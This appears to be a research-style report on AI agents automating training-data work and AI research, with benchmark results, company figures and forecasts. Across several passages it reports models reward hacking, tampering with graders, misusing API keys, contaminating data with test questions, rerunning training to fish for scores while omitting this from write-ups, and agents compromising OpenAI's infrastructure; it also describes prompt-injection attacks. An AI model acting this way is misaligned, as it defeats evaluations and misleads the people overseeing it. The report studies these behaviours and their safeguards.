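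The covariance depends on the tasks, and so on the agent that writes them. If a verifier is easy to fool, attempts that try to fool it succeed more often, and training makes the habit more common. Agents that clone existing tasks, as some did in AutoDataBench, would also copy any weaknesses in their verifiers. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because thinking about the grader earns reward in every environment, while a habit suited to one environment doesn't. This is a hypothesis about real models, but if it holds, even a broad and well-made collection of tasks could encourage reward-seeking.

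More testing of the usual kind doesn't help much, since a reward-seeking model will try to do well on any test it recognises. Højmark and colleagues also show cases where a model treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and chose its answer accordingly. Their method partly avoids this problem by putting the belief into the training data instead of the prompt. A developer could run it on successive checkpoints, before and after adding agent-written tasks.

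### Locks, audits and people

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides the best data on prevention. It gave 13 models multi-step tasks that could be shortcut, for example by skipping a check or tampering with the function that measures success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited a shortcut in 0% of attempts, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9%, the highest. DeepSeek-V3, a model closely related to R1-Zero but without the same reinforcement learning, did so in 0.6%.

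Simple changes to the environment lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without lowering task success, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. However, the models tested are now old, and some that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max also broke PostTrainBench's rules after long stretches of failed training. A safeguard that works in a short, easy trial may therefore fail during longer, harder work.

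Restricting access would have prevented several of the incidents in PostTrainBench. If grading ran on a separate machine, the agent would never hold the API key and couldn't edit the grading software, something a Codex agent did in an early version of the benchmark. Written rules were less effective, because an explicit ban on other uses of the key made misuse much rarer but did not end it, according to Rank and colleagues.

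Curation-Bench has stricter controls. Its software locks the training and the tests, and it checks each dataset before training to reject exact copies of test questions and answers and long passages shared with the tests. This audit would have stopped MiniMax M2.5's copy of GPQA and probably Opus 4.6's renamed functions, but not a paraphrased test question. Kang and colleagues don't report how much contamination the audit caught or missed. The software also saves each round's script, list of chosen examples, audit result and scores, so a person can reconstruct how a dataset was made.

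There is much less evidence for human review. The reviewer in ParetoRSI-Gym picked data that raised scores and was not looking for poison or hidden traits. Reviewers' time is probably better spent reading the agent's code than the data. In PostTrainBench, several agents labelled their contamination in plain English, and in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification in the model's reasoning. A reviewer who relied on such notes would have missed the other 28%.

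## What do AI companies report about models doing this work?

Outside researchers mostly test agents on small target models. AI companies can watch agents help build their largest models, and can use agents that nobody else has. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account in 2026 of how agents help build their models, with many figures about code and experiments but very little about training data.

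OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of agents used by the company's researchers into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It puts datasets in the building phase with code and doesn't discuss them separately. In January, the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, though high-level planning was still a tiny share. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, has no figures on preparing training data. Agents may well do a lot of data work at both companies, but outsiders can't tell how much.

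### Training data written by models

The clearest examples of model-made data at OpenAI concern safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes training against GPT-Red, an agent that attacks other models. In one kind of attack, outside material such as a web page contains a malicious instruction meant to divert the model from the user's request. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's tests, up from 96.23%.

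GPT-Red's methods shaped both the training and this test, so the model may partly have learned one attacker's patterns. OpenAI guarded against this when it tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Half of those prompts came from an attacker that had produced no training data, and GPT-6 Astra still refused at a high rate. It also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several turns and were quite different from those used in training.

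OpenAI also describes safety examples for biology that start from threat scenarios and combine synthetic text with records of real use. For cybersecurity, it added partly synthetic environments in which the model practises acting safely. The company doesn't explain how much of this people designed, so these examples show models working inside a data pipeline but not whether an agent could have planned one.

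The same is true of the open-weight models whose data pipelines are public. For example, Arcee's pipeline uses generated pretraining text, and Laguna's searches automatically for a mixture of sources.

### What the companies counted

Most of the published figures describe AI research in general:

| Source and date | Measure | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Running time of agents | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Set the research priorities |
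| OpenAI, last six months | Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | Over half of the successes needed at least one intervention | Set the tasks and steered the agents |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Lines of code added to the company's codebase | Claude wrote more than 80% | Directed the work and reviewed code |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Directed the work and reviewed code |
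| Anthropic, May 2026 | Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76%, up 50 points in six months | Set the problems |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Survey of 130 research staff | Median estimate of about 4 times the output | Estimated their own gains |

An agent can run for hours without producing anything useful, so running time measures only how much the agents worked. Spending has the same limitation. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent output a day at the prices customers pay, and the 90th-percentile researcher used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

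The success rates are more relevant, but the two companies define success differently. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude clearly completed the task without correction, while OpenAI also counts tasks that succeeded after a person stepped in. Both use a model to judge outcomes, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the model labeled uncertain. If those were mostly failures, OpenAI's published rates are too high.

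Together, Anthropic's two code figures also seem to conflict with its statement that engineers now mostly direct and review. If engineers add eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times an engineer's previous total output. The likely explanation is that Claude's true share is well above 80%, since Anthropic notes that it can't trace all of Claude's code and that the remainder includes files generated by other software.

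### Does more code mean faster research?

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, calculated that the figure still implies that each researcher's output more than doubled. The calculation assumes that code is as good per line as it was before 2025 and no more verbose. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

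The survey asked staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview, which was Anthropic's strongest model at the time, with what they would have produced without AI. A fourfold gain is a very strong claim because, if the mix of work stays the same, a project that took four days must now take one. Agents would have to save three quarters of total working time, which includes meetings, reading and waiting for results. If coding took up half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous would only double their output.

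The survey had no control group working without AI, so respondents had to imagine the comparison. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower than they reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the estimate of well-informed Anthropic staff closer to 1.5 times. In a separate survey, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated such gains.

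People also use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes made the company's service more reliable, but they didn't save four years of research if nobody would have spent that time on them.

### Experiments with a goal that people set

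Anthropic has more direct evidence on experiments. Every new model receives the code for training a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without failing any of the original checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how slow the original code was, so real training runs wouldn't speed up nearly as much.

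In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. This bears on training data, because developers may one day have to train models on answers from supervisors that know less than the models do. The measure was

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. With a floor of 60 and a ceiling of 80, for example, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two researchers recovered 23% in about a week, and the agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000 of computing.

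The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as the two people did, assuming 40-hour weeks. That extra work is part of what makes agents useful, but because of it, the comparison doesn't show that the agents had better ideas per hour of work.

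In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a much less successful attempt. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training technique, and compared the results with a published human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

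Much of the difference may come from the human work used for comparison. Anthropic compared its agents with what two people did in one week. Owen and Bye set a far harder standard by choosing a technique that had already succeeded and earned a paper. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also fell short of the original result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training.

Both agents in that test also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, as agents had in the data-selection experiments. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand, which used up some of the time an agent is supposed to save.

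How well models choose the next experiment is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would have done instead. A judging model, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. If both rates hold for Mythos Preview, its suggestions would be rated better more than half the time overall only if researchers went off course in more than two thirds of these decisions.

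### The AI research tests in system cards

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with a set of five AI research tasks:

| Test | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find the causes of 41 real faults in OpenAI's experiments |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware |
| NanoGPT | Make a small pretraining run reach a target sooner |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Build data for a base model and post-train it |
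| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 data science and machine-learning problems |

The debugging test would be hard for an outside benchmark to reproduce, because the faults come from private experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 of 41. In some tasks, it had to detect a bad training environment or misaligned behaviour without a hint about what to look for. An agent that builds training data needs the same skill, as Kimi K2.6's trouble with its faulty converter showed.

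PostTrainBench Lite is the only one of the five that requires the agent to construct training data for a language model. It keeps three of the full benchmark's base models and four of its seven tests, and it halves the time to five hours. For each of the 12 pairings of model and test, the reward is the share of the gap to the official model that the agent closed, limited to between 0 and 1. The four tests are AIME, GSM8K, HumanEval and BFCL, which tests function calling. The Lite version drops the open-ended tests on health and writing, where the choice of data seemed to matter most. Function calling now makes up a quarter of the pairings, so if all pairings count equally, an agent that matched the official models at function calling and achieved nothing else would score 0.25. Because negative results count as 0, an agent that makes a model worse gets the same reward as one that leaves it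 unchanged.

NanoGPT is the test closest to pretraining. Its score is the share of training time the agent saves. The best human solution saves 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that results on such a small task don't show that a model could design and run pretraining at full scale.

### Has a model crossed a threshold?

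Anthropic and OpenAI each have a safety framework with a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 sets the threshold at compressing two years of progress into one, according to an online summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called High and Critical. In its April 2025 version, a model reached High if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would as their assistant.

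GPT-6 Astra's debugging score in September was below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Two months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Anthropic has not declared its threshold crossed. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, it judged that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. This is weak evidence that a threshold based on the pace of research has not been crossed, because agents could double that pace by coding and running experiments even if none of them could replace a single researcher. In May, METR (2026) raised this objection to Anthropic's February risk report, saying that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR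 also thought the report's staff survey was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the risk. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes an internal survey of 18 researchers, one of whom thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher.

The dispute has since sharpened. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again without declaring the threshold crossed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disagreed with that decision, citing METR's estimate that AI research at Anthropic runs about 1.9 times as fast as before. That is almost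 exactly the threshold, which is a doubling of pace. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains, so it can't settle whether the pace has doubled.

AI companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate their models' progress, because fast progress attracts investors and customers, while crossing a threshold can require costly safeguards. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its account of self-improvement while preparing to go public. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who saw in the account "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". Admissions against a company's interest, such as OpenAI's figure for interventions or Anthropic's warning about its own line counts, are easier to trust.

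Outside review is only a partial check on what companies report. METR saw unpublished data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of its reasoning, though METR, unlike Anthropic, does not sell models.

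### The work that people still do

At both companies, people choose the research directions and decide which results to trust. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can check it, so an automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. The company doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises, which take up engineers' time.

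People also have to step in when agents cause trouble. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments, brought it back with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. In August it restricted Astra further, and the computing time for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so a company that wants to slow such research has to limit more than one model.

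Companies also still pay people to make training tasks, and Mechanize expects the price of a good task to rise. If agents could reliably write such tasks for about $12 each, the market for human-made tasks should be shrinking. But companies may mostly be paying for tasks in areas where agents are weakest. For example, a company could pay lawyers and doctors to write tasks whose solutions no program can check, while agents write most of its coding tasks.

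## What does automated data work imply for forecasts of AI research?

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and some outside forecasters expect one in 2027. Agents that build training data make these dates more plausible only if data accounts for much of AI progress and nothing else delays the research.

### How much progress comes from data

Researchers usually divide the sources of AI progress into growth in computing power and algorithmic progress, meaning anything that lets a model reach the same ability with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026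 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a figure that includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post (*backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN, 2026). Outsiders had typically guessed higher, so they had probably attributed to computing power some progress that came from better methods or data.

Neither estimate shows what data contributed. Algorithmic progress is what remains after subtracting the effect of computing power, so a better filter for web pages counts towards it just as a better network design does.

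Controlled experiments show that training data can matter a lot. Li and colleagues raised a model's MMLU score from 35% to 44% by changing one filter, and Kang, Ardalani and colleagues reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster by rephrasing a third of the text. Taken at face value, that speedup equals about a year of algorithmic progress, but it was measured against unfiltered web text, which no leading developer uses, so the gain over current practice must be smaller.

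Kaplan's figures also show how much now happens after pretraining. They compare a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, with its score on an index that merges many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article, lists them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
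| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. Since the main data for reinforcement learning are tasks with a way to score attempts, an agent that writes good tasks may now be more useful than one that filters web pages well.

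The 22 points are not all due to data, though, because OpenAI also spent more computing time on reinforcement learning, and o3 reasons at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, but these changes came so close together that nobody could separate their effects. On this evidence, data could be a modest part of algorithmic progress or most of it.

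### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent on data. If agents do the data work ten times faster, it takes three days and the project takes 73, so the whole project goes 100/73 = 1.37 times as fast. If the data work took no time at all, the project would still take 70 days, a speed-up of 1.43. In general, if data work takes a share s of the time and becomes k times faster,

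overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The 30% is only an illustration, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't say how much of their researchers' time goes into data. The result depends more on that share than on how fast the agents are:

| Share of time spent on data (s) | Data work 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
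| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |

Checking the agents' work reduces the gain. If people spend six days checking what the agents did in three, the project takes 79 days and the speed-up falls from 1.37 to 1.27.

### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law holds if a project needs fixed amounts of each kind of work. In practice, a team whose data work becomes cheap will do more of it and less of something else. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one kind of work can replace another. If the team divides its time in the best way, the formula becomes

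overall speed-up = ((1 − s) + s × k^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1)).

With σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law. For s = 0.3 and k = 10, the results are:

| σ | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 |
| 1 (the limit of the formula, kˢ) | 2.00 |
| 2 (easy substitution) | 3.70 |

When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Kwa's analysis of the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic depends on the same point. If coding took up half of engineers' time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, they would have no use for more than twice as much code, however fast they could write it. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that either much of the extra code is worth little or engineers are using code in place of other work. Similarly, a team with cheap data can use more of it and skip some of the selection. In Curation-Bench, ten times as many random examples worked as well as Opus 4.7's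 careful selection.

The formula also leaves out work that nobody did before. In AutoMaster, GPT-6 Astra looked for bad habits in recordings of successful attempts. If a team never had time to do this at scale, using an agent saves it no time but improves its data.

Computing power, however, limits how much automated data work can speed up research. OpenRSI, a planned benchmark for research agents, lists sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run, or about $17,000 to $63,000 at $3 an hour. On 1,000 chips, the largest would take about 21 hours. If preparing the data for such a run took a day, an agent that did it in a minute would cut the cycle roughly in half, but an even faster agent would save less than another minute. Adding agents wouldn't help either once all the chips were busy.

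When chips are scarce, choosing better experiments helps more than preparing them faster. If half of a team's experiments reveal nothing new, an agent that recognised those experiments in advance would double what the team learns from the same chips, even if it saved no working time. This takes judgement about what to try next, which agents lacked in most of the data experiments. In Curation-Bench, for example, almost half of Claude Code's rounds were shallow adjustments.

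### Running a pipeline and inventing a method

Owen and Bye list dataset creation among the things AI can already do. In InnovationEval, they tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a harder task, inventing a new training method. Each agent had to come up with the idea, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, starting from a strong existing method and without internet access. The human result to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

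GPT-5.6 Sol was the better of the two agents, achieving 15% of SDPO's gain, but even that improvement seems to have come from older methods available to it. Both agents inflated their scores with repeated runs. In their write-ups, they described their mechanisms at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work that their own reasoning showed they had used.

The newer models' results suggest that a lack of ideas was not the only problem. Claude Fable 5.1 probably knew SDPO from its training data and started to build it, but gave up after several experiments failed. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO, and its write-up didn't mention the technique. Fable 5 also failed to match the original result when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper.

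GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when the work followed a known pattern. In RSIBench-Data, it built data that raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 12% to 33%, and on PostTrainBench it closed about two thirds of the gap to the official models. Automated data work is therefore weak evidence that a model can invent new methods. InnovationEval has limits too. It covers only one technique, which was successful, while most ideas that human researchers try also fail.

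### What a time horizon measures

METR's results look far more impressive. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve of roughly this form to a model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

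where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. With b = 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h/4, so a model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours has an 80% horizon of five.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. According to METR's earlier *Progress Report* (2026), when progress was easy to verify, agents finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker when a task needed strategic judgement.

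METR has since tried to measure that judgement directly by asking models to design new tests of AI systems. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are getting better at designing tests. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those of a year ago "clearly below the bar".

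METR and InnovationEval can both be right, because their tasks differ in how quickly an agent learns whether its approach is working. An agent that has to make a program faster can test a hundred versions in an afternoon and keep the best. In InnovationEval, each test is a training run with a noisy result, and most ideas fail for reasons that can't be inferred from the score. Epoch AI's comparison fits this explanation. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

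Data work falls between these cases. Agents do well at the parts a program can check immediately, such as whether a file is valid or a task's verifier runs. Finding out whether the data improve a model takes a training run, and there the agents make the same mistakes as in InnovationEval, including repeating a policy until it scores better by chance.

### Horizons inside companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. Extrapolating METR's older results gives the best models of early September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam compares this with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff's tasks turn out. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

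Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR has since measured time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, so the 80% horizon must be shorter than that. With b = 1, it would be about seven hours, which is still more than 30 times OpenAI's figure.

An 80% horizon also falls sharply if some tasks fail whatever their length, for example because the request was unclear or the task was impossible. If 15% of tasks fail for such reasons, the curve starts at 0.85 instead of 1, and success drops to 80% at h/16 instead of h/4. If 20% fail, success stays below 80% on even the shortest tasks, so the horizon is zero. The internal figures therefore depend on how messy the work is as well as how long a task agents can handle. Research is also messy, so this supports Naam's main point that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how much of a researcher's job agents can take over.

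### When software improvement feeds on itself

The most dramatic forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, which produces better AI. In 2025, the research organisation Forethought examined when such a loop would speed up on its own through better software, without more chips. Software here means everything except hardware, including training data.

Let A be the quality of the software and R the total research effort so far, and suppose that

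A = Rʳ,

so each doubling of total effort brings r doublings of software quality. Once AI does all the research, effort arrives at a rate proportional to A, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Doubling A requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), while the workforce doubles. Each doubling of A therefore takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, research gets harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows down. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Five doublings then take 24 months with r = 1.2, 30 months with r = 1, and 44 months with r = 0.8.

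The most disputable assumption is that research effort grows in step with software quality, since researchers also need chips to run experiments. If effort depends on AI labour with weight a and on a fixed supply of chips with weight 1 − a, the factor becomes 2^(1/r − a), and progress accelerates only if a × r is above 1. With a = 0.5, r must exceed 2. People who think computing power limits the speed of research are in effect arguing that a is low.

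A good reply to this argument is that better software also makes experiments cheaper. Training a model as good as GPT-2 now costs a few hundred times less than it did in 2019, so a fixed supply of chips can run far more experiments of that size. The reply holds only if small experiments predict full-scale results, and for data policies those predictions become less reliable as the policies become more alike.

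Evidence from inside Anthropic could help settle the dispute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks there that would stop progress from speeding up further. However, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version, and METR says much of the withheld evidence has several plausible interpretations.

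### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* and has updated its forecasts several times this year. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described a simple way to predict an "automated coder". At this point, the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Let U be the factor by which AI speeds up coding. If U − 1 doubles every D months, the time left is

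D × log₂((U needed − 1) / (U now − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimates a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. These estimates give 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, and so a date of May 2028.

The forecast date is quite sensitive to how much AI speeds up work today, which nobody knows well. A METR study of developers found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks that range is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in their own output. With everything else unchanged, a speed-up of 1.2 times moves the date to about May 2029, and a speed-up of 4 times moves it to September 2027.

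The three forecasters also weighed other methods and disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They had changed the full model so that software improvements make the AI better only after a training run, which lowers the chance of a very fast take-off. This change matters for data work because a new dataset has no effect until someone trains a model on it.

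METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecasters' minds. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as the historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 (about 2 to the power of 0.8). Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4%. Assuming that nobody deliberately slows down, all of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI.

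| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how automated its tasks are | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, using only the runs that reach 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |

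The agreement between these methods' dates is less impressive than it looks, because most of the methods rely on evidence from the same company. If AI accounts for the same share of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4. The low end would not have been much of a surprise. Mowshowitz notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year.

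The bottleneck formula also shows why a factor of 1.7 is a strong claim. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress by 1.7 means much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, since progress also depends on computing power. Without substitution, agents would have to eliminate at least 41% of research time, because 1/(1 − 0.41) is about 1.7. Instant data work with s = 0.3 would eliminate only 30%, so reaching 1.7 requires either that data work take up a larger share of the time or that agents speed up much other work too.

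### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI progress have recently erred on the slow side. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
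| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but Todd finds that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its own scenario, *AI 2027*, which made the scenario slightly too fast but still closer than most forecasts.

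Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The record is therefore a good reason to expect faster progress than forecasters predict on checkable tasks, but a weaker reason to expect it in research judgement, because there were few measures of that to forecast.

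Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But METR's November estimate of up to 27 hours is close to the original prediction. The comparison is loose because METR used harder tasks in November, and the same problem affects every forecast that extrapolates from time horizons.

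The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Each change followed new evidence, but forecasts that shift by seven months or more in a single update are unlikely to be accurate to the nearest quarter.

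### What evidence on data pipelines would change

Evidence that agents do data work quickly should barely change the newest forecasts. METR's estimate covers all of Anthropic's progress, so it already includes whatever agents contribute to the company's data. Multiplying it by 1.37 for data would count the same gain twice.

The data studies are more informative about whether the speed-up can continue. Suppose r is 1.2 and 30% of software progress comes from data. If improvements in data stopped and nobody moved the effort elsewhere, r would fall by 30% to 0.84, and progress accelerates only when r is above 1. A share of 17% would bring r down to 1. The table also shows what happens if research depends partly on a fixed supply of chips. All the numbers are illustrative, and the first doubling takes six months in each case.

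| Case | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2, no limit from chips | 11% shorter | 24 months |
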